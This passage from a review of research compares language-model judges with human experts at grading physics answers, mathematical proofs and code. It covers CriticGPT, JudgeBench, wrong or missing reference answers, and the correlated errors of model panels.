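*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human markers on four kinds of work at Durham University. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, but only the first three marked plots. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's marks and the human marks when the model had no reference solution. A value of 1 means the model and the humans ranked the answers in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

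| Format | Items | Models' correlation with human marks | Agreement among human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 answers | 0.72 to 0.85 | All three gave the same mark on 76.7% |
| University examination questions | 771 answers | 0.61 to 0.69 | Not measured |
| Essays | 55 scripts of five essays each | −0.01 to 0.15 | Average correlation of 0.05 |
| Plots of data and simulations | 1,400 plots from 100 submissions | 0.84 to 0.91 | Average differences of 2.4 to 5.2 marks out of 70 |

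Both the models and the human markers did badly on essays. Five experienced markers ranked the scripts in nearly unrelated orders, so their average mark is a poor answer key. Using it as one also made the models look better than they were when Yeadon and colleagues showed them sample essays with marks. The error of the models' average mark fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, less than half the usual difference between two human markers (6.8), but the correlation with the human average stayed close to zero.

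The models' marks were in roughly the right range but did not distinguish the better essays from the worse ones. When five markers barely agree, their average marks differ little from one essay to the next. The published figures imply that a marker who gave every essay 66 without reading it would have been off by only about 2 points, which is more accurate than the models were.

School and textbook questions allow a better comparison. The three human markers could see the reference answer. When the models could see it too, their average errors ranged from 6.5% to 11.2% of the available marks, compared with 5.1% for the human markers, measured against the majority of the three. As with the medical panels, each marker's own vote counts towards the majority, which lowers the marker's measured error. The published agreement rates imply that a marker differed from the majority on about 9% of answers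 but from another individual marker on about 16%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was probably about as accurate as a single marker, and the weaker models were somewhat less accurate.

In some cases, all five models contradicted the human mark. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer being marked was 4.2 million newtons, which is the weight of the water alone, while the key gives 28 million because it includes the pressure of the air above. Without the key, all five models gave this answer full marks. They also made the opposite mistake, giving no marks to an answer of 9.361 yards where the key had 9.4, although 9.361 is the more exact figure.

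GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the school, textbook and examination questions. Yeadon and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because students may make different mistakes. Preference labels usually concern text written by models, so model-written answers are closer to that task than student answers would be, though these older models' mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current ones.

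### Students' solutions and models' solutions

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, measured how much it matters whether a student or a language model wrote a solution. They collected 224 high school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems on topics such as sequences and conic sections, and had language models write another 224 in the style of students. Experts marked both sets by the same process. Four model judges received the problem, the reference solution and a rubric that assigned points to each step.

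| Judge | Same mark as the expert: students' answers | Same mark as the expert: models' answers | Off by two points or more: students' answers | Off by two points or more: models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
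| Second human marker, 50 answers | 82.0% | Not measured | 0% | Not measured |

This is one of the clearest wins for human experts among these comparisons. The second marker, who used the same rubric without seeing the first marks, matched them more than twice as often as the best model did and was never off by two points. A sample of fifty answers is enough to establish a gap this large.

The experts' lead is probably smaller on answers written by models, on which every judge did better. The size of the reduction is unknown because those answers had no second human marker. Mao and colleagues attribute the judges' weaker performance on students' answers to less predictable mistakes. They found that the models' errors fell into tight clusters, while the students' were more varied. Data preparation may also explain some of the difference, since only the students' answers went through handwriting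 recognition and translation. Mao and colleagues removed answers with serious transcription problems, but smaller problems may remain.

The models often erred by grading too leniently. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score and the expert's differed by two points or more. In 26, they disagreed about how severely to penalize an error, and Gemini often gave credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation. In another 20, the expert deducted more points than Gemini for a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

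Some examinations normally give credit for correct work after a slip, so part of the disagreement may be over marking customs rather than mathematics. Instructions or examples would probably resolve a difference in customs, but they didn't resolve this disagreement. Mao and colleagues tried several prompts and also showed the judges two marked answers to the same problem, and the two strongest judges still matched the expert on fewer than 40% of the students' answers. Telling Gemini to verify the work before marking raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

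Model judges came closer to experts in *PHYSELITE* by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), a set of 11,586 physics problems at international olympiad level. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were given the reference, and each broke a solution into steps and marked every step as right, partly right or wrong. Experts marked 800 of these model-written solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the three judges' average mark and the expert's mark ranged from 0.06 in mechanics to 0.13 in optics.

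These small gaps don't show that the judges equalled the experts. Two experts who marked the same 400 solutions had an agreement rate of 0.95, while pairs of model judges had rates between 0.81 and 0.87. Xu and colleagues don't report the average difference between the two experts' marks, which a direct comparison would need. Averaging over three judges also hides some of each judge's mistakes.

One disagreement was over a solution that correctly gave the change in entropy when two identical balls at different temperatures come into contact. GPT-5.2 gave half a mark for a step because the solution didn't explain the reversible process behind the formula, while the expert gave full marks because the formula is standard. The model was the stricter marker here, unlike in most of Gemini's disputes over students' answers.

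### Grading mathematical proofs

Marking a proof requires following the whole argument, because there is no final number to check. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for problems from mathematics competitions. Thirteen human judges, all of whom had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the human judges on 90.8% of the proofs it was tested on, which Dekoninck and colleagues describe as on a par with human performance.

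About a tenth of the proofs had two human judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If their errors were independent, each judge was right about 95% of the time, as Dekoninck and colleagues calculate. The same reasoning gives an estimate for GPT-5. If the labels in its test are 95% accurate and its errors are independent of theirs, then its accuracy q satisfies

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.908, so q = 0.95

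GPT-5 and a human judge would then be equally accurate. A perfect judge would have matched only 95% of the labels, so the 90.8% understates GPT-5's accuracy under these assumptions.

Both estimates are probably too high, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and other careful readers are likely to miss the same error. After the first several hundred proofs, the human judges also saw a list of possible problems that o4-mini had produced, but no verdict. Their rate of agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly, which suggests that the lists biased them little.

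Other studies report that models agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another, but they do not always measure the two kinds of agreement in the same way. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers and then settled their differences. The best models' grades correlated with the settled grades as well as, or slightly better than, the experts' original grades correlated with each other. As in VeriFact, however, the researchers compared the models with a combined verdict but each expert with only one colleague.

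Very high correlations can come from comparing averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between an automatic grader and human experts on easier and harder olympiad proofs. These figures compare the average grades of 14 models, not the grades of individual proofs. If the grader is too harsh on one proof and too lenient on another, the errors cancel out in the average. The correlation was 0.87 across 170 models. The researchers recommend using the grader alongside human checks when individual grades have to be right. Averages may be enough for a developer who wants to rank models, but a preference label requires the grader to judge a particular pair correctly.

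For individual proofs, agreement with human grades depends heavily on which models judge and how many grades are combined. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a single grade from Nemotron, an Nvidia model, had a correlation of only 0.56 with human grades on 90 proofs. Averaging five grades raised the correlation to 0.73, and combining Nemotron with Gemini raised it above 0.8. Repeated grading helps when a judge's mistakes vary between attempts. It did not help in Mahmud's tests on hardware designs, where the models nearly always repeated the same verdict. The version of a model also matters. Gemini 2.5 gave grades 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 on a seven-point scale, mostly because it gave partial credit where the newer version gave none. The human grades were closer to Gemini 3.1's.

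*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best inexpensive open models agree with experts' pass-or-fail labels as well as frontier models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Passing a proof only when several verdicts were unanimous let through fewer wrong proofs than a majority vote did, but also fewer correct ones.

Expert grading takes far more time than grading by a language model. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of university-level proofs, 48 people with doctoral training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent over 1,000 hours grading. Each received only problems from areas where they had published. When two experts graded the same problem and disagreed, a third settled the disagreement.

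Even specialists agree less when problems are closer to research. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians graded solutions to the same 43 research-level questions. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the logic contained an error in only 66.7%. On a scale from 0 to 3 for overall progress, they gave the same grade 56.2% of the time. The researchers expect the main graders to do better, because each marks answers to a question from their own specialty.

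## Results in coding

In coding, the answer key can depend less on expert judgment than in medicine and mathematics, where many comparisons rely on physicians' verdicts or markers' grades. A tester can run a program to see whether it works, or insert a bug at a known line, whereas mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof has a gap. Someone still has to read each review and decide whether it mentions the inserted bug, but that is far easier than finding the bug.

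### How OpenAI trained a critic

OpenAI compared human and model reviewers in this way in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code written by ChatGPT. It quotes passages from the code and comments on what is wrong with each. The researchers trained it as follows:

1. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
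2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule.
3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on its overall quality and on several specific points, such as whether it caught the bug and whether it reported a problem that did not exist.
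4. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.
5. When CriticGPT reviewed new code, a search generated 28 candidate critiques. It chose the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticised.

In one example, a function is supposed to make a list of n separate lists. The altered version repeats a single list n times. The output looks the same at first, but changing one list changes all of them.

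The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of the bug. They also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

### What the critic and the contractors caught

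The human reviewers were contractors who label ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code and consult manuals, whereas the critic worked from the text of the question and answer. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. These conditions were generous compared with those in Wang and colleagues' study, where radiologists spent about a minute on each report.

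In a study by McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The paper shows the rates in a bar chart without printed values.

ChatGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had more time and better tools. ChatGPT had no special training on inserted bugs, and the contractors had selected many of them because it sometimes missed them, which should have lowered its score. However, all the code in the test contained a known bug, so the catch rates do not show how often each reviewer would have rejected correct code.

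McAleese and colleagues also tested bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that an earlier rater had noticed. The table shows how often raters preferred one critique to another.

| Kind of bug | Comparison | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | Model over contractor | More than 80% |
| ChatGPT's own | CriticGPT over contractor | 62.8% |
| ChatGPT's own | Contractor with CriticGPT over contractor alone | 60.4% |
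| ChatGPT's own | CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The researchers give 69% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the preference for CriticGPT over the contractors would run from about 58% to 67%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the odds in CriticGPT's favour fall from at least 4 to 1 on inserted bugs to about 1.7 to 1 on bugs ChatGPT made itself.

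Neither set fairly represents the bugs a developer would want reviewers to find. A person had already caught every bug in the second set, which favours human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that these bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to spot. A sample that included the bugs no rater had noticed would probably have been harder for the contractors, though possibly for the models too.

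The researchers attribute most of the contractors' poor performance to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers also warn that these contractors do not represent the best possible human performance, and think some people could surely have beaten the models.

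The most important of these causes may have little to do with ability. A contractor who stops looking after finding one serious bug will miss others they could have found, and clearer instructions or different pay might change that. The result is still relevant to anyone buying preference labels, because these were the people OpenAI paid to produce them. It is much weaker evidence of how well a specialist would review code that uses a familiar library.

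McAleese and colleagues then looked for mistakes in existing labels. They ran CriticGPT, without the search, on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

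This suggests that CriticGPT found real mistakes that the first raters had missed, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse than average. A convincing critique could also have lowered the rating of a good answer.

### The cost of catching more bugs

The contractors reported far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than either model. CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that its rate was still quite high. In one sample, a program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir", but checked only whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly warned that a folder with a similar name would also pass this check. It also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked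 to write to them.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, so scoring reviewers only by catch rate favours those who complain about everything. In CriticGPT's search, a larger bonus per criticised passage produced longer critiques, which caught more problems but also contained more false claims. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two to five comments each, and do not know which setting would produce the best training data.

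Without the search, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT at finding bugs that ChatGPT itself had written. It made fewer false claims, but it had learned to leave out kinds of errors that contractors rarely inserted. Inserted bugs can therefore distort both a critic's training and a test of its accuracy.

Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could edit it. These teams wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors alone. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they were about as thorough and made fewer false claims. The contractors often removed comments but seldom added any, so the teams probably missed most of the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

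OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that raters preferred the critiques of these human-CriticGPT teams to those of contractors working alone 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, not that the teams found 60% more bugs. Raters preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the contractors' slightly more often than they preferred the teams' critiques to the contractors', but the difference is well within the margin of error.

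OpenAI has since changed its priorities for reviewers that engineers use directly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accept that their newer reviewer will miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. They give a formula for the expected value of a comment. If P is the chance that the comment is right, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the further damage from a false alarm, then the comment is worthwhile when

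P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0, so P > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. The comment is worthwhile if it has more than a 29% chance of being right. The threshold falls if people can check comments faster. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of automated bug warnings in industry, reports that explanations from a model cut the average time for checking a warning from about ten minutes to three. If only the checking time changed by that much, the threshold would fall to 19%.

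At the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, the share of confirmed reports was far below this level. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the project permanently closed its programme of rewards for security bugs after AI-generated submissions pushed that share below 5%. At 5%, with the same ten-minute assumptions, each confirmed bug would have to save at least six and a half hours. The low rate partly reflects people who submitted reports without checking them, so it does not measure the accuracy of a carefully used model.

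Adding more model reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) finds that extra reviewers catch more of the important bugs but raise more false alarms. Using another model to filter the comments removes some false alarms but may also remove correct comments. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 model agents, including some told to argue against the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that did not exist. This would have been almost impossible if their errors had been independent. The researchers found that a single practical test disproved their most instructive false report after further argument among the agents had failed to.

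Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code before reporting anything. Access to such tools is one reason why results from 2024 may understate what current reviewers can do.

### Choosing the program that works

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment, reported only in an appendix, on choosing between two responses, which is the judgment a preference label records. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems. In each pair, one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the one that passed and could not run either program.

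The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power. They had sampled many solutions to find one that passed, but gave the critic one attempt to explain what was wrong with each. A critic that finds many inserted bugs may therefore still be little help to someone labeling preferences on hard problems.

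In the coding part of JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues gave model judges nearly the same task, with 42 pairs of contest solutions, each shown in both orders. The 95% confidence intervals below were calculated from the published scores.

| Model judge | Pairs right out of 42 | Accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 59.5% | 44% to 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 | 64.3% | 49% to 77% |
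| o3-mini, low reasoning setting | 35 | 83.3% | 69% to 92% |
| o3-mini, medium | 39 | 92.9% | 81% to 97% |
| o3-mini, high | 42 | 100% | 92% to 100% |

GPT-4o was at a disadvantage as a judge because it had written the pairs, and it could solve 74% of the same problems itself. The interval around its score as a judge includes 50%, the score expected from consistent guessing. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, which is also chance level for them because they score each response separately and are unaffected by order.

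A perfect score on 42 pairs doesn't prove that a judge never makes mistakes. The lower limit of the interval is the accuracy p at which a judge would get all 42 right only 2.5% of the time:

p⁴² = 0.025, so p = 0.916

o3-mini could therefore be wrong on about one such pair in twelve. Its lead at the high setting over the medium one rests on three pairs, which is too few to rule out chance. The lead over the low setting rests on seven pairs, all in favour of the high setting, and chance would produce so one-sided a result less than 2% of the time.

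JudgeBench has no score for programmers, and its coding part is now poorly suited to comparing them with models. o3-mini got a perfect score, so an expert could at best tie with it, even if the expert was more accurate on such problems in general. The model's lead would be statistically significant only if the expert missed at least six pairs, for a score of 86% or less. McAleese and colleagues measured people's choices on similar pairs, and Tan and colleagues measured models' choices, but the pairs were different, so the two experiments can't be used together to compare people with models.

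### Code review in 2025 and 2026

To repeat OpenAI's comparison today, a tester would have professional developers and a current model judge the same code, then score both against executed tests or inserted bugs. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described below each make only part of this comparison, so they give only indirect evidence about whether current model judges are better than professional developers.

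*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares human code reviewers with ChatGPT. The researchers classified 447 improvements that the reviewers had suggested for 179 proposed changes to Java and Python projects, then asked ChatGPT to review the same changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many issues that the reviewers had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

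If the human reviews had served as the answer key, ChatGPT would have had a sensitivity of 10%, and all its additional comments would have counted as false alarms. The researchers inspected those comments and found that many were not false alarms. The human reviewers evidently did not list everything that could be improved, and many suggestions about code quality have no right answer that a test could confirm. The study shows that people and ChatGPT notice different things, but not which of them is more accurate.

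*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) has a more independent answer key. Participants wrote tests for a program, and the researchers ran the tests on 37 versions of it, each with a different inserted bug, and on a version without the inserted bugs, where a failing test was normally a false alarm. Thirty participants had help from a language model, and the researchers compared them with 48 people who had worked without one in an earlier experiment.

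One of the 30 participants with a model's help found no bugs, compared with 7 of the 48 without. Chance or differences between the participants could explain this. The difference in false alarms is clearer, since 27 of the 30 people with help raised at least one, compared with 32 of the 48 without. This is the same trade-off as in the CriticGPT study, although here people wrote tests instead of judging someone else's code. The help may have led them to write more tests, which would give them more chances to be wrong.

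Other studies test only people or only models. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they reviewed four Python files with inserted faults, some with passages labelled as written by a language model. The files averaged 77 lines, and each session lasted up to ten minutes, a fifth of the time that OpenAI's contractors typically spent on one short answer. The same files could be used to compare people with a model judge, but the time limit would favour the model.

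*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* tested language-model systems that sort the warnings of a static analyser, a program that looks for likely bugs without running the code. The best system was right about 93% to 94% of the time, but its recall was below the 90% that enterprises expect, so the researchers still recommend some manual review. They conclude that it could save work by replacing at least one round of human checking, but this doesn't mean it is more accurate than the people it would replace.

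Trębacz and colleagues have evidence from much wider use. By October 2025, their reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This shows that engineers find many of the comments useful, but an author may also ignore a warning about a real bug or make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer. To measure recall directly, the researchers used issues that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether new problems the reviewer reports are real.

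## Why model judges and experts get verdicts wrong

### Solving a question and judging an answer

A judge who can't see the correct answer has to work it out or find a flaw in the response. One would therefore expect a model that is good at solving a kind of question to be good at judging answers to it. Tan and colleagues checked this by having four models from 2024 answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. These totals conceal large differences between subjects:

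| Model | Mathematics solved (of 56) | Mathematics judged | Coding solved (of 42) | Coding judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 42 | 31 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 | 37 | 37 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 39 | 28 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 36 | 27 | 11 |

Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning appear to be swapped in the paper, since they correspond to whole numbers of questions only when switched. With the scores corrected, Llama judged only one more mathematics problem correctly than it solved.

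All four models were better at judging than at solving in mathematics, but worse in coding. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors are easier to spot in mathematics than in code. A wrong calculation is visible on the page, but a judge may have to think of an unusual input to see that a program fails. Scoring explains part of the difference in coding, because a judge had to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, while a solver needed to be right only once. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding problems and scored 59.5% as a judge. If its mistakes in the two orders were independent and it called no ties, its judging score would correspond to about 77% when each pair is shown once, slightly above its solving score.

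The similar totals are also less surprising than they look. The prompt told each judge to write its own answer first, so a judge could choose the response that matched it. GPT-4o also wrote the response pairs, so when it answered a question wrongly as a judge, its answer probably often matched the mistake in the wrong response. It would then judge correctly about as often as it solved questions correctly.

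A judge that guessed whenever it couldn't solve a question should do better than that. Outside coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 61.4% of the questions. Guessing afresh at each showing on the rest would have brought it to

0.614 + 0.386 × 0.25 = 0.71

or 71%, but it scored 64.3%. Some wrong responses must therefore have misled it, either on questions it couldn't solve or on ones it could.

Models have become better judges as they have become better at solving problems. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1% on JudgeBench, o1-preview 75.4% and o3-mini 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. From GPT-4o to o3-mini, the score rose by 40 points in coding and 36 in reasoning but only 17 in knowledge, where o3-mini still misjudged about a third of the pairs. More reasoning does little to make up for a missing fact, so a specialist who knows it can probably add the most on knowledge questions.

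Newer judges miss far fewer pairs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports scores of 94.7% for Anthropic's Opus and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The rise from o3-mini's 80.9% is approximate because the scoring rules differ. The published differences imply that GPT-5.6 scored about 84% without reasoning. Fourteen "decision models", which like JEV return a verdict without written reasoning, scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. Li and colleagues likewise found that JEV (78.6%) and the best open decision model (82.6%) scored well below the strongest reasoning judges.

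### What happens when the model doesn't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested question by question whether a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve, which similar averages can't show. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour writing and verifying each one. One question concerns telephones leased for two years from April 2023, with payments of $3,000 at the start and $9,000 after each year. The expense for 2023 is nine months' share of the total, or $7,875, although the company has paid only $3,000. A judge that can't apply the accounting rule could easily accept $3,000.

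The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 responses from six models. Three annotators marked each response using the reference answer, and the financial professionals who had written the finance questions marked the responses to those questions. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows the judges' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when choosing between a correct and an incorrect response.

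| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If GPT-4o never called a tie and the correct response came first in half the pairs, a kappa of 0.30 would mean it chose correctly on 65% of pairs, and 0.16 would mean 58%. With an expert's reference, it would have chosen correctly on about 92%.

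Writing an answer before judging helps only when the answer is right. In Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic example, GPT-4 could solve the problem, so its own solution was a good reference. When a model can't solve a question, its solution is a wrong reference, and GPT-4o judged worse with a wrong reference than with none.

Judging one response at a time was harder still. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. The judges also accepted wrong responses more often when the responses were their own, a bias related to the family favouritism that Philipp and colleagues found on MedQADE.

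This study uses the experts' verdicts as the answer key, and the experts marked with the same references that the best-performing judges saw. Some of the higher agreement may therefore come from judges and experts following the same references. The questions a model failed may also have been harder to mark, but difficulty alone can't explain the result, because GPT-4o's agreement on the same questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it received the reference.

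### Wrong references and missing ones

To test whether any reference would help, Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' references to give wrong answers while looking much the same. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa for single responses was 0.69 with the experts' references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the altered ones. A reference taken from an unrelated question gave 0.50, about the same as none. An answer written by GPT-4o and confirmed by the experts gave 0.61, close to the result with the experts' own references given the margins of error. The correctness of the reference mattered more than who wrote it.

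Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for those MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Most of the harm from an altered reference came from judges rejecting correct responses that didn't match it. Occasionally a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict between a reference and a judge's own knowledge by replacing the correct answer in the reference with an incorrect name or other entity. Scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned. Including a reference in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will mark strictly against it. Overruling the reference is useful when it is wrong, but a mistaken model may overrule a correct one.

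Without a reference answer, judge models usually err by being too lenient. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, examined this in three languages. They first measured how much the judge models knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference and where it appeared. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) summarises their finding as showing that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern with 12 judge models and responses to 5,000 prompts. Ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed between runs. The researchers suggest that most responses look strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

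This leniency is a particular problem in medicine, where a wrong answer can still use the correct terms. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes model judges that confused long-standing diagnoses with newly inferred ones when checking medical codes, and so overrated the models being tested. The review also reports errors other than leniency, in which judges invented flaws or changed the task.

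A correct reference answer can mislead a judge when other answers are also good. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 on 500 pairs when given a reference answer, 0.852 when given relevant knowledge instead, and 0.645 when given neither. The researchers note that part of the gain is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, where many wordings are acceptable, the reference led the judge to mark more correct sentences as wrong, although the increase was significant under only one of two scoring methods. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges gave low scores to correct short answers that the references omitted.

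Experts may catch errors that model judges miss. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, the medical experts tended to focus on errors that mattered clinically or changed the meaning. The model judge relied more on overlap with the reference's wording and often failed to notice when an answer was wrong in context or off the point.

### Panels of models that make the same mistakes

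Taking the majority verdict of several models can correct these mistakes to the extent that the models are wrong on different items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and other texts that people had already rated. They compared JEV with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three inexpensive models from different companies that reason before answering.

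The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all, and counted how often three other models gave the same wrong rating. They also estimated how often each model's general habits would produce the same error, using its ratings of other items with the same criterion and correct rating. The three models repeated JEV's error in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an estimated 50.3%. Their median rating matched JEV's wrong rating on 82 of the 84 items.

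Neither more reasoning nor switching to each company's more expensive model helped, with repeat rates of 97.2% and 94.8% respectively. The problem also occurred outside JEV. On the most confident errors of a decision model from Perplexity, the middle rating was the same wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases.

Many of these "errors" are debatable. On the sets with several human ratings per item, the raters were unanimous on only 10 of 72 sampled errors. JEV gave the lowest grade in all 12 sampled errors about learners' essays, while the recorded grade was usually one level higher. On these essays, the models may share a strict reading of the rating scale rather than a false belief.

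HealthBench provides better evidence of shared mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch sampled 12 of JEV's confident errors from it. Physicians were unanimous on 11 of them, yet the three models repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, against an expected 10. This is a small sample of JEV's most extreme errors. Across all 92 of its HealthBench errors, the models repeated its answer 55.8% of the time, about twice the expected 27.5%.

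Suppose a panel has three models, each right on 80% of items with two possible verdicts. All three make some of the same errors, and the rest of their errors are independent.

| Share of each model's errors common to all three | Majority verdict is right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 1.5% |
| Half | 86.9% | 13.8% |
| Nine-tenths | 81.9% | 19.1% |

When the models share half of their errors, the panel still beats a single model by seven points. But a unanimous verdict, which looks especially trustworthy, is wrong about nine times as often as it would be if the errors were independent. A developer who sent experts only the items on which the models disagreed would miss all of these mistakes, so experts also need to check some items on which the models agree.

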